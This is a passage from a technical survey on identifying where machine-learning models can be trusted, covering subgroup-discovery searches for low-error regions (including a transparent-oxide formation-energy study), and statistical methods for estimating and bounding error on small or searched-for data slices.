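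In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) searched for groups on which a classifier's AUC was unusually low, at first without a factor for size. On the Adult census table, the top five groups averaged 27 people, close to the permitted minimum of 20, and none passed a significance test on separate data. The team then added weights for size and for the balance between the two classes, a penalty for redundant conditions and a filter for chance findings. The new top five averaged 6,492 people.

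Users can change the balance by raising coverage to the power w and the improvement to the power 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. Setting w to 0.5 gives the same ranking as plain impact. In the example, the medium region ranks first when w is between about 0.18 and 0.71. The tiny region ranks first below that range, and the large region ranks first above it.

Multiplied out, the formula for impact is a sum over the examples in the region, each contributing the overall average error minus its own error, divided by the number of test examples. A material therefore raises the score if its error is below the model's overall average and lowers it if its error is above. That average may have nothing to do with the error limit the user needs. As Sutton and colleagues warn, a positive impact only means that the model does better inside the region than overall. Establishing a trusted operating range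 also requires comparing the error inside the region with the user's limit.

### Searching for the best selector

The search first turns each feature into a few yes-or-no conditions, with thresholds that separate clusters of its values. In the main study this gave 312 conditions, which can form about 5 million selectors with three conditions and 387 million with four. The general problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

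In *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery*, Boley, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017) describe branch and bound, the practical way to search for selectors. Like SliceLine, it computes an upper limit on the scores of the narrower selectors in a branch and skips the branch if that limit is below the best score found so far.

For impact, the limit is easy to calculate. It is the score a selector would get if it picked out exactly the examples in the region with below-average errors. No selector in the branch can beat this, because leaving out a good example or including a bad one lowers the score. Suppose a selector picks 100 of the 500 materials, and 40 of them have below-average errors, with a mean of 9. The limit is then 40/500 × (14 − 9) = 0.4. The medium region has already scored 2.64, so the search can skip this branch. The search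 also treats selectors that pick out the same examples as one.

With 600 materials and all 312 conditions, the search took 11 seconds on one computer, while fitting one of the models took ten minutes. The result is the best selector that can be formed from these conditions on the available data.

### Three models of one curve

Sutton and colleagues first tried the method on invented data, where they knew what each model ought to get wrong. Each example has two features, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently around 0. The value to predict is

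y = x₁³ − x₁ + noise

The noise grows exponentially with x₂, so x₁ almost completely determines y when x₂ is low, but y is close to random when x₂ is high. The team fitted three models and searched for a region where each one works well.

| Model | Region with the highest impact |
|---|---|
| Linear | x₁ between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| Gaussian | x₁ between −3.3 and 3.1, and x₂ at most 0.1 |
| Polynomial | x₂ between −3.5 and 0.1 |

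The linear model can only predict a flat surface, which stays close to the curve in a thin strip around the middle.

The Gaussian model bases each prediction mainly on nearby training examples. It follows the curve well where the noise is low, but not at extreme values of x₁, where the curve is steep and there are few examples.

The polynomial model has a cubic shape built in, so it needs no limit on x₁. But it also fits the noise at high x₂, and because its terms affect the whole surface, this spoils its predictions at very low x₂, where the data contain almost no noise. Although the Gaussian and polynomial models have similar average errors, the point x₁ = 4, x₂ = −1 lies inside the polynomial model's region but outside the Gaussian model's.

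### Three thousand oxides

The main study concerned transparent conducting oxides, which are used in touch screens and solar cells because they let light through and carry electric current. The data came from a public competition and covered 3,000 oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium. The models predicted formation energy, a measure of a crystal's stability, in thousandths of an electronvolt per metal atom (meV per cation).

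Three of the models used the same fitting procedure and differed only in how they represented a crystal. MBTR records how many atoms of each element there are and how far apart pairs of atoms lie. SOAP describes the density of neighbours within 10 ångströms (Å), or one billionth of a metre, of each atom. The n-gram model, which won the competition, counts chains of up to four linked atoms, an idea from language processing.

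These representations have between 472 and 1,400 dimensions, and a rule written in them would mean little to a chemist. So the search used a separate list of plain features: the proportions of the three metals, the average distances between neighbouring atoms, and the size and shape of the unit cell (the block that repeats to form the crystal). It used the same list for every model, so the models' regions can be compared.

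The team trained each model on 2,400 materials and kept 600 for testing. They searched for a selector on 500 of the 600 and measured its coverage and error on the other 100. They did this six times, so that each test material was used for validation once, and kept the selector that came up most often.

They also needed to decide how large an error could be before the predictions stopped being useful. A chemist typically wants to know which of several possible crystal structures is the most stable. If the model's errors are smaller than half the energy gap between two structures, it will rank them correctly. Half the average gap between the most stable structure and the second most stable is 24.9 meV per cation.

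In the table, a, b and c are the sides of the unit cell from longest to shortest, γ is the angle between a and b, and β is the angle between a and c. Al–O and Ga–O are the average distances from aluminium and gallium atoms to neighbouring oxygen atoms. Errors are in meV per cation.

| Model | Selector | Coverage | Average error, overall and inside | Errors above 24.9, overall and inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
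| MBTR | at least 50 atoms in the cell, γ at most 98.83°, Al–O at most 2.06 Å | 44% | 14.2, 7.6 | 12.8%, 1.7% |
| SOAP | a/c at most 3.87, γ below 90.35°, β at least 88.68° | 78% | 14.1, 11.7 | 13.3%, 9.0% |
| n-gram | b at least 5.59 Å, γ below 90.35°, Al–O at most 2.06 Å, Ga–O at most 2.07 Å | 52% | 14.7, 10.2 | 16.2%, 10.8% |

Average error alone gives no basis for choosing between these three models, and all of them make too many large errors for screening. MBTR is accurate enough for screening inside its region, where its 95th-percentile error, which only one prediction in twenty exceeds, falls from 54.1 to 18.8, below the limit. A chemist would need another method for the other 56% of materials. The 1.7% is a rough figure because it represents about three materials out of 176, from the four splits that count towards the average, each with about 44 validation materials inside the region.

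A fourth model used only the averaged properties of a material's atoms, such as their mass and radius, so it had to predict the same energy for crystals with the same composition but different structures. Its average error was 65.5 overall and 60.2 inside the best region, which covered 85% of the materials. Sutton and colleagues had expected to find no useful region, because even the best possible predictions from composition alone would have an average error of 32.6.

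### What the selectors revealed

SOAP's selector excludes long, thin unit cells, in which the longest side is more than 3.87 times the shortest. Sutton and colleagues suspected that the cut-off radius was the cause, since the longest cells in the data measure about 24 Å and a radius of 10 Å could give a distorted picture of an atom's surroundings. They rebuilt the model with larger radii and searched for a selector again. The limit on the ratio barely changed at 20 Å, but it disappeared at 30 Å, which is longer than any cell in the data. This is good evidence that the radius was responsible. Some trouble with cell shape may remain, since the new selector requires the shortest side to be at least 4.05 Å.

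MBTR may also work better on cells with at least 50 atoms because it does not adjust its counts for cell size. It therefore represents a large cell and a small one differently even when their atoms are arranged alike. The team reported no experiment that tests this explanation.

Sutton and colleagues also measured how far the regions overlap, dividing the number of materials in both regions by the number in at least one. The result was 0.57 for MBTR and SOAP, 0.61 for n-gram and SOAP, and 0.66 for n-gram and MBTR. They conclude that the selectors describe substantially different groups. But MBTR's region covers 44% of the materials and SOAP's covers 78%, so their overlap could hardly exceed 0.57 even if MBTR's region lay entirely inside SOAP's. Nearly everything in MBTR's region must therefore also be in SOAP's, which means the models differ more in the size of their regions than in the kinds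 of crystal those regions contain.

### How much depends on the set-up

The most frequent selector appeared in four of the six splits for MBTR and SOAP, and in five for the n-gram model. Any two of the 500-material search sets share 400 materials, so this agreement is weaker evidence than independent sets would give. The other selectors could also differ a good deal. For SOAP, one required the angle between b and c to be below 61 degrees, and the other required at least 61. Choosing the most frequent selector also uses all 600 test materials, so the validation sets are not completely independent of the final choice.

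The choice of loss matters even more. The selectors in the table come from a search on relative error, which is the error divided by the size of the true value. The team preferred it because absolute error tends to rise with formation energy, so a search on absolute error would partly select materials by their energy. When they repeated the search with absolute error, the models differed less. MBTR's region and SOAP's each covered 65% of the materials, with average errors of 8.9 and 8.6, and the two models had the same selector in most splits. Even the composition-only model now had a region, though its error of 36.9 was still above the limit. Relative error therefore suits a developer comparing models, but a chemist with a limit in meV should search on the error in meV.

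MBTR's lead also depends on how the search weights coverage against improvement. With another weighting, the search selects a region for SOAP that matches MBTR's in both. The standard search did not select it because a larger region scored higher.

A model's errors may also be smaller inside a region because the materials there are easier to predict. If their energies are all similar, even a crude model will have a small error. To check, the team divided each model's average error by the average distance of the true energies from their median. For MBTR this ratio fell from 17% overall to 12% inside the region, and for the n-gram model from 17% to 14%. For SOAP it fell only from 16% to 15%, a change no larger than the variation between splits. So MBTR does model its region better, but most of SOAP's modest gain may come from easier materials. A chemist who only needs small errors can use either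 kind of region.

A low average can also hide a few very large errors. Boley and colleagues point out that scores based only on size and average favour a large, scattered group over a smaller, consistent one with the same average. They propose multiplying coverage by one minus the ratio of the group's spread to the overall spread, and show that branch and bound can still find the best group efficiently. The oxide study used plain impact, and 9% of the errors in SOAP's region were still above the limit.

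Retraining a model on only the materials in its region doesn't always lower its error there. In the oxide study, it lowered the error by 1.5 meV per cation for MBTR and 1.0 for SOAP, but raised it by 0.1 for the n-gram model. Materials outside a region are harder to predict on average, but training on them can still improve predictions inside it.

### Starting from the worst predictions

*Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models* (Panapitiya and Saldanha, 2023) finds the examples a model handles worst and rules out the feature values associated with them, instead of searching for a region where the model works well. The model in the paper predicts how well a molecule dissolves in water.

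They split 20,229 molecules at random into training and validation sets 1,000 times and fitted the model each time, which gave about 100 validation errors for each molecule. They took the mean and the standard deviation of those errors, rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, and combined them:

outlier-ness = √(mean error² + standard deviation²)

A molecule scores high if the model is usually wrong about it, or if the error changes a lot with the training data. The top 20% count as outliers.

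Next, they looked for features on which the outliers reach more extreme values than the other molecules. For each such feature, they set a threshold using the box-plot rule for stray points. The upper threshold is the third quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles, and the lower threshold is the first quartile minus the same amount. They ranked these thresholds by the average outlier-ness of the molecules each one excludes, then applied them cumulatively. Each new threshold can only shrink the region, which produces a series of nested boxes. A user can stop at the box in which the model is accurate enough.

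The first 21 thresholds removed 10.6% of the 1,641 test molecules and lowered the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, from 1.04 to 0.90. Removing the same number of molecules at random made no difference. The improvement is smaller than MBTR's, but MBTR's selector excludes more than half of the materials. Several of the thresholds removed no test molecules.

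In the same study, standard anomaly detectors flagged 2,693 of the 4,046 outliers as structurally unusual, but the other 1,353 looked ordinary. Many of these closely resemble molecules with very different solubility, either because the features miss a small but important structural difference or because a solubility measurement is wrong. No rule based on structure will catch them, however good the search. Another 5,765 molecules were structurally unusual but not especially hard for the model to predict, so excluding molecules just for being unusual would discard many good predictions.

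Panapitiya and Saldanha also trained a classifier to recognise the structurally unusual outliers from all the features at once. It did about as well as the thresholds when it removed few molecules and better when it removed many, but its boundary isn't a rule people can read.

### Regions that one box cannot describe

Suppose a pedestrian detector works by day, but at night only on streets with lamps. No rule that joins conditions only with "and" can describe this region using just time of day and street lamps. The search has to settle for either "day" alone or "street lamps" alone, and each leaves out part of the region.

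Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, study this problem for subgroup discovery in general. They assume the input space divides into pieces, called atoms, and that the outcome has the same distribution throughout each atom. They prove that, for any minimum subgroup size, some best subgroup consists of whole atoms plus at most part of one more. A rule describing such a subgroup usually needs "or" as well as "and".

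Their method, AtomSD, splits the data with a decision tree and then adds pieces greedily, because choosing the best combination is NP-hard. It had the best average rank on 19 datasets over a wide range of minimum sizes. The user sets the minimum size directly, which avoids the hidden trade-off in a product like impact. AtomSD looks for unusually high or low outcomes, so using it to map model error would mean setting the loss as the outcome and checking whether the loss is high or low. Foppa and Scheffler (2025) also optimise several criteria at once, but they look for materials with exceptional properties rather than for low model error.

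Branch and bound guarantees the highest score on the data at hand, which is different from finding the true boundary of a region. Izzo, Liu and Zou (2023), in *Data-Driven Subgroup Identification for Linear Regression*, offer a guarantee of the second kind. Their method, DDGroup, fits a linear model and its region together:

1. It fits a linear model to each example's nearest neighbours and keeps the neighbourhood with the smallest error.
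2. It rejects every example in the dataset that lies too far from that model's predictions.
3. It grows a box outwards from the centre of the neighbourhood, stopping each side when it meets a rejected example.

If one linear model holds within some box, the probability that the region found contains that box approaches 1 as the data grow, and the region's excess volume shrinks to zero. The proof also assumes that outcomes are much noisier outside the box than inside. Izzo and colleagues put the required factor at no more than 50 and expect it could be far smaller. *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (Izzo and Melvin, 2025) extends the approach to models of time until failure and applies it to simulated jet engines.

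Rules can also describe where a model is certain or uncertain. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method searches for subgroups with readable descriptions in which these sets are unusually small or large.

However, a model's certainty can be a poor guide to its error. In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested CHGNet, a model that predicts the energies of materials and the forces between their atoms. They measured its uncertainty by how much its predictions changed when they moved the atoms slightly. Across 200 materials, this uncertainty had almost no correlation with whether the model failed (0.04, where 1 is perfect).

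Basu and Chakraborty also wrote a rule for where CHGNet is reliable. A material satisfies it if no element has an atomic number above 70, the mean atomic mass is at most 164 units, and the band gap, which governs how the material conducts electricity, is at least 0.92 electronvolts. They then built computer-checked proofs on this rule. The proofs establish that the conclusions follow from the stated physical assumptions, but the rule hardly separates good predictions from bad. CHGNet was reliable on 7.2% of the 97 materials that satisfied the rule, compared with 6.8% of all materials.

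## How many examples does a slice need?

CHGNet's 7.2% success rate under the rule represents seven successes among 97 materials. Another 97 materials of the same kind could easily have produced four successes or twelve, and the data are consistent with any true rate from about 3.5% to 14%. The rule may therefore be twice as good as no rule, or worse than no rule. Every per-slice error estimate has this uncertainty, which grows as the slice shrinks.

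Suppose a model makes four errors on a slice of 20 examples. The estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42%. Intervals computed this way contain the true error rate in about 95% of repeated samples. A user who can accept an error rate of at most 12% can't tell from these 20 examples whether the slice belongs in the trusted operating range.

| Examples | Errors | Estimate | 95% interval |
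|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 17% to 24% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 18% to 22% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many examples.

These intervals use a method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The textbook formula is different. For an observed error rate p on n examples, it gives

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

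which is 2.5% to 37.5% for the slice of 20. This formula treats the observed rate as if it were the true one when working out how much the estimate would vary between samples. Wilson's method tries every possible true rate and keeps those under which the observed result would not be surprising. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several methods on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian interval, which were both close to 95% even on small sets.

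### When the model makes no errors

A model that makes no errors on a slice's test examples may still fail on others, but the textbook confidence interval has zero width in this case, which implies that the model never fails there. A better upper bound is the highest error rate at which a perfect score would still be plausible. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 independent examples right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no errors in 300 such examples can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

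For other sizes, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples. A perfect score on 20 examples only supports a claim that the error is below about 14%, which isn't enough if the limit is 12%. A test that allows one error needs 473 examples to support the 1% claim, and the tester has to choose that test before starting. Adding examples after each failure until the bound looks acceptable gives the model extra chances to pass.

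The examples must also be independent. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) analysed the errors of five speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. A system that misunderstands someone once will probably misunderstand them again, so a tester learns much less from 40 recordings of one person than from recordings of 40 people. When the team treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender together had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they averaged the recordings by speaker, the intervals became much wider and that evidence disappeared. Similarly, 300 photographs from one night drive do not support a claim of 1% error at night.

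Collecting more examples doesn't correct bias in how they are selected. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used a collection of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples that were about twice as likely to include responses the user had rejected, as might happen if a company mainly reviews complaints. As the samples grew, the bias stayed the same, but the intervals narrowed around the wrong value and missed the true value more often.

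### Borrowing from other slices

Testers often can't get hundreds of examples for every slice. Herlihy and colleagues split a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Testers usually leave such small groups out or merge them into a category like "other".

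Shrinkage is an alternative that pulls a noisy estimate for a small slice towards a value predicted from other slices. Survey statisticians have long used it to estimate quantities such as income in small places. A common version is empirical Bayes, which Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, applied to language models. Their estimator is

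estimate = w × (the slice's own error) + (1 − w) × (predicted error)

w = A/(A + V)

V is the variance of the slice's own average, which measures how much that average would change from sample to sample. A is the variance of the true slice errors around their predicted values.

Take the slice with four errors in 20, and suppose that other slices predict an error of 10%. Suppose also that true slice errors vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then

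V = 0.2 × 0.8/20 = 0.008

A = 0.05² = 0.0025

w = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.008) ≈ 0.24

estimate = 0.24 × 20% + 0.76 × 10% ≈ 12.4%

The slice's own data get about a quarter of the weight. If the slice had 2,000 examples and the same 20% error, that weight, w, would be 0.97 and the estimate would be 19.7%.

A is unknown in practice, so the method estimates it from all the slices. It squares the gap between each slice's own error and its prediction, subtracts V, and averages the results. This average estimates the variation that sampling noise can't explain. If the average is negative, the method sets A to zero and uses the prediction alone for every slice.

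Estimating V from the slice's own error rate also causes a problem. If the slice has no errors, V is zero and w is 1, so the estimated error is 0% however few examples the slice has. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by pooling the noise estimate across slices and dividing it by each slice's size.

The formula assumes that true errors typically differ from their predicted values by the same amount in every slice. Fogliato and colleagues used boosted decision trees to predict each slice's accuracy from the question text, the language model's confidence and the model's identity. They tested four small language models on a range of multiple-choice datasets, with slices defined mostly by topic. On average, empirical Bayes had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the plain per-slice average. With equal slices of 10, 20 and 50 questions, the typical reductions were 19%, 16% and 14%, respectively.

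These gains are equivalent to a small number of extra examples. The plain average's mean squared error is inversely proportional to slice size, so a 19% reduction at 10 questions has the same effect as adding about two questions, and a 14% reduction at 50 has the same effect as adding about eight. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most slices were large, shrinkage instead raised the mean squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016.

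### Better predictions for small slices

Other methods differ mainly in how they use the rest of the data. Structured regression, the method of Herlihy and colleagues, predicts each slice's error from a sum of terms: one for each attribute, such as "female" or "over 80", one for the slice itself, and some for background facts such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. It chooses the terms' coefficients to minimise

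Σ (predicted error − slice's own error)²/V + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients)

When λ is zero, the terms for individual slices make each slice's estimate equal to its plain average. When λ is very large, every slice gets the same estimate. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to part of the data and tests it on the rest, picks a value in between. The method assumes that a few terms explain most of the differences between slices.

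On the diabetes data, structured regression was much more accurate than plain averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. When Fogliato and colleagues tried the method on their question-answering datasets with 20 questions per slice, its mean squared error averaged 27% below that of the plain average, but the gain varied widely between datasets.

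*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating a medical model's performance from the scores it assigns to individual patients. A second statistical model, the evaluation model, describes how those scores are distributed for each combination of patient group, medical background and true outcome. For example, it might assume that the scores follow a bell curve whose centre depends on age, sex and whether the patient was readmitted to hospital. The tester simulates many scores from the fitted evaluation model and computes the AUC or false positive rate from them. The method requires that the medical model outputs scores and that the evaluation model describes them correctly.

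Miller and colleagues tested model-based metrics on simulated heart-disease predictions and on samples from 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. The gains over plain estimates were largest in the smallest groups. In all six versions of the heart-disease simulation, at least one evaluation model beat the plain estimates, but an evaluation model that was too simple could do worse than no model. The model-based intervals also contained the true value too rarely. On samples of the hospital data, plain 95% intervals for AUC contained it 95% of the time. Intervals from an evaluation model with only demographics and the outcome contained it 22% of the time, and adding diagnoses and earlier hospital visits raised this to 87%. When Herlihy and colleagues compared the methods on diabetes data, model-based metrics were less accurate than structured regression and empirical Bayes.

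SureMap, by Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, treats a slice's true error as a sum of random effects. For slices defined by sex and age,

true error = shared effect + sex effect + age effect + the slice's own effect

SureMap models each kind of effect as normally distributed with its own spread. If the age effects vary a lot and the sex effects hardly at all, a slice's estimate draws mostly on other slices of the same age. SureMap finds the most probable true errors given the plain averages, assuming that the noise in those averages is normally distributed and of known size. It tunes the spreads with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates squared error without the true values, so it doesn't need to set any data aside.

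SureMap gave more accurate estimates than plain averages and structured regression on a diabetes dataset and the Adult census table, with the largest gains on small groups. It can also use summary figures from other organisations that have tested the same model. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on data from California and evaluated it separately in 50 other states and territories. Sharing information across these places typically halved the average absolute error of the estimates, though it increased the error in two of them. On 20 sets of voice recordings, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Halving the error is equivalent to having about four times as many examples, a far larger gain than Fogliato and colleagues found within single datasets.

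Kawano and colleagues measured how much each part of such a method reduces error. They estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on 34 types of task with about 27 graded answers for each. The plain averages had a typical error (root mean squared) of 8.2 percentage points. Shrinking them all towards a common average barely helped. The team then rated each question's difficulty by the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly. Adjusting each average for how hard its sampled questions happened to be reduced the error to 7.4 points. Shrinking the adjusted averages towards predictions from each task type's average difficulty reduced it to 6.1, and letting related task types share information reduced it to 5.9.

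That last figure is equivalent to grading about twice as many answers. When the guide was weaker, consisting of a single earlier model's answers, the best result was 7.0. A tester with small slices should therefore first check whether any information already recorded for every example predicts where the model fails.

### The slice that really is different

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide the slice a tester most needs to find. Suppose the slice of 20 has eight errors instead of four. Its own error rate is now 40%, V is 0.012 and w falls to 0.17, so the shrunken estimate is 15.2%, less than 3 points higher than it was with half as many errors. If the model really fails on 40% of these inputs, a table of shrunken estimates will make the slice look only slightly worse than the rest.

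This happened in the speech recognition study, where structured regression moved the estimates for Black men, who had the highest error rates, and white women, who had the lowest, towards the average. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that SureMap is biased towards finding less disparity and say it is extremely important to look at the confidence intervals too. But intervals are not always enough. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that a standard shrinkage model gave efficient but overconfident estimates for small groups in educational assessments.

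Even a valid guarantee may not hold for a particular slice. The empirical Bayes intervals that Fogliato and colleagues use contain the true value 95% of the time on average across slices. With 100 slices, the five expected misses could all fall on the most unusual slices. Fogliato and colleagues warn that someone who cares about only a few slices should not minimise the average error over all of them.

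There is also a good case for shrinkage, because an extreme result in a small slice is often partly bad luck, and people tend to read too much into it. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage drug trials that shrinkage can predict better than standard subgroup estimates. Shrinkage also weakens as a slice grows, so an exceptional slice with 2,000 examples keeps nearly all of its own estimate, though one with 20 does not.

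Another response is to share information across slices without assuming the slices are alike. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) uses structure shared between tasks to make estimates more precise, but its statistical guarantees hold even if the tasks have nothing in common.

Several checks can reveal when borrowing has gone wrong. Miller and colleagues compare their evaluation model with a simple description of the scores, fitted separately to each group. If the simple description predicts held-out scores better, they advise revising the evaluation model or going back to the plain estimate. Herlihy and colleagues test whether adding terms to a regression significantly improves its fit, which can reveal an effect specific to a combination such as older Hispanic women. In small samples, failing to find an effect is weak evidence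 that there is none. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in how often the diabetes model missed patients who were later readmitted, and concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question.

Kawano and colleagues developed a cross-validation score for choosing between plain and shrunken estimates. It corrects for noise in the held-out data, which otherwise makes every method look worse than it is. On the chatbot ratings, the corrected estimate of the chosen method's error was 1.07 times the true value, compared with 4 times for uncorrected cross-validation. But the score adds up errors over all the slices, so it can fail to reveal that one slice is badly estimated.

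A tester can also check a single slice directly. Even if the true error in the example above were 20%, two standard deviations above the predicted 15.2%, eight or more errors in 20 would occur only about 3% of the time. The high error count may still be due to chance, particularly if the slice is the worst of many, but it is sensible to collect more examples of it before relying on the prediction.

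### Best estimate or upper bound?

A shrunken estimate suits decisions where overestimates and underestimates are about equally harmful. If an engineer is choosing which slices to collect more data for, ranking two of them in the wrong order does little harm. A company forecasting total errors across all slices also needs best estimates, since adding up upper bounds would overstate the total.

In safety decisions, the question is usually whether to allow the model to operate on a particular slice, and wrongly allowing it can do far more harm than wrongly forbidding it. If the error rate must stay below a limit, the decision should be based on an upper bound, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the data.

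If the limit is 15%, the slice with four errors in 20 would pass on its shrunken estimate of 12.4% but fail on its 95% upper bound, which is about 20% under the same assumptions. The slice's own data alone give an upper bound of about 40%. The gap between 20% and 40% comes entirely from the assumption that true error rates stay within a few points of the prediction, and 20 examples are too few to test that assumption for this slice. When a failure could kill someone, the bound from the slice's own data is the safer choice.

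The number of examples needed depends on how far the true error is below the limit. To show at 95% confidence that the error is below 12%, a tester needs at least 24 examples, and with only 24 the model must get every one right. A model with a true error of 2% on the slice does so about 62% of the time. If the true error is 10%, the tester needs roughly 700 examples for an even chance of showing that it is below 12%.

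## Is a weak slice real or a product of chance?

A 95% interval for a slice is valid only if the tester chose the slice before seeing the model's errors. A search for weak slices selects those with high error rates, so it returns slices where the model did badly by chance along with slices where it is actually weak.

Suppose a model has a true error of 10% on every kind of input, and a tester divides 10,000 examples into 100 slices of 100. The measured errors will scatter around 10%, with the worst slice typically at about 18% and the best at about 3%. An engineer who collects more data for the worst slice wastes money. A user with a limit of 5% who adds the best slice to the trusted operating range makes a more dangerous mistake, because the model will fail there twice as often as the limit allows.

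Testing each slice for significance still produces false alarms when there are many slices. At the usual 5% level, a slice that is no different from the rest has a 5% chance of looking different. With 100 such slices, an average of five will look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Even 20 tests give a chance above 64%, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out. Slices from a real table overlap, so their tests are not independent and the 99.4% is only a guide, but the average is still five false alarms.

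### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy, which Sutton and colleagues used, is to split the test data in two, search one part (the discovery set) for weak slices, and measure the chosen slices on the other (the holdout set). The holdout error of a chosen slice is then an unbiased estimate of its true error. However, splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for both stages. The estimate can also become biased again if the tester uses the holdout results to adjust the slices and then measures them on the same holdout set. And a tester who tests 50 slices on the holdout set still has 50 chances of a false alarm.

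A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose a model makes 20 errors on 100 examples, and eight of those errors fall in a slice of 20 examples. The error rate is 40% inside the slice and 15% outside, a gap of 25 points. The tester randomly shuffles the slice's membership labels many times, keeping its size at 20, and counts how often the gap is at least 25 points in either direction. This happens in about 2.5% of shuffles, which is the slice's p-value. For a single slice chosen in advance, this is fair evidence of a real difference. In a search through 100 slices like this one, chance alone would produce two or three gaps as large.

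The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adjusts the standard of evidence to the number of tests. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are due to chance. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which

p-value ≤ (chosen rate) × r / (number of tests)

and reports the slices up to that rank. With ten slices and a rate of 10%, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.011, 0.028 and 0.045, and the other six are above 0.2, the procedure reports three slices. Separate tests at the 5% level would report four. A stricter method, which limits the chance of even one false finding to 10%, would hold every slice to 0.01 and report one.

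Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but some searches use earlier results to choose the next test. SliceFinder therefore uses alpha-investing, according to *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. The search starts with a budget of error probability, uses part of it on each test and regains some whenever a result is significant. This controls an error rate closely related to the false discovery rate. The order of the tests matters because a long run of non-significant results early on leaves little budget for later slices.

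In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. The models reported whatever they judged to be a pattern, with no correction for chance. The team then tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40% and 95% of the findings were false, depending on the search method.

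They next split the queries evenly between the search and separate tests, and applied a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that works however strongly the patterns are correlated. It scores each pattern by the money a gambler would end up with after starting with one dollar and betting against "no effect". If the search may propose up to 20 patterns and the target rate is 10%, a pattern must reach $200 to count as a discovery on its own, or $100 if another pattern also reaches $100. The correction brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target, but the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries.

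Part of that loss may come from having to set the maximum number of patterns in advance. The team's method, DISCO, bases its standard of evidence on the number of patterns it actually tested. To keep this valid, the default version hides the target model's answers from the part of the search that chooses what to test. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with a comparable guarantee.

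### Bounds that hold for every group

For a trusted operating range, the user needs an upper bound on the error that remains valid even though a search picked the region. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, obtain such bounds with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test set by resampling the old one:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, allowing repeats.
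2. For every group under consideration, calculate how far its error in the new sample has moved from its error in the original data. Scale these movements so that small groups, whose errors always move more, don't dominate.
3. Record the largest movement in any group.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and take the value that 95% of the recorded movements stay below.

That value sets the margin for every group. For groups that are not too small, the result is roughly

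upper bound = measured error + c/√(examples in the group)

where c is the same for all of them. Because the margin allows for the most extreme group in each resample, it covers whichever group the user later picks. Groups below a chosen size, such as 1% of the data, get much wider margins.

In one example, a model predicted a range of values that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The only input was a number between 0 and 5, and Cherian and Candès considered all 1,275 intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. With 95% confidence, the predicted ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2. A user can look through all the intervals before choosing one and still rely on its bound.

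The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In a simulation with 90% bounds, all the bounds held at once in 84% of trials with 100 test examples and in 88% with 1,600. With 100 examples, the method certified only 15% of the intervals whose true error was below the limit, compared with 74% with 1,600.

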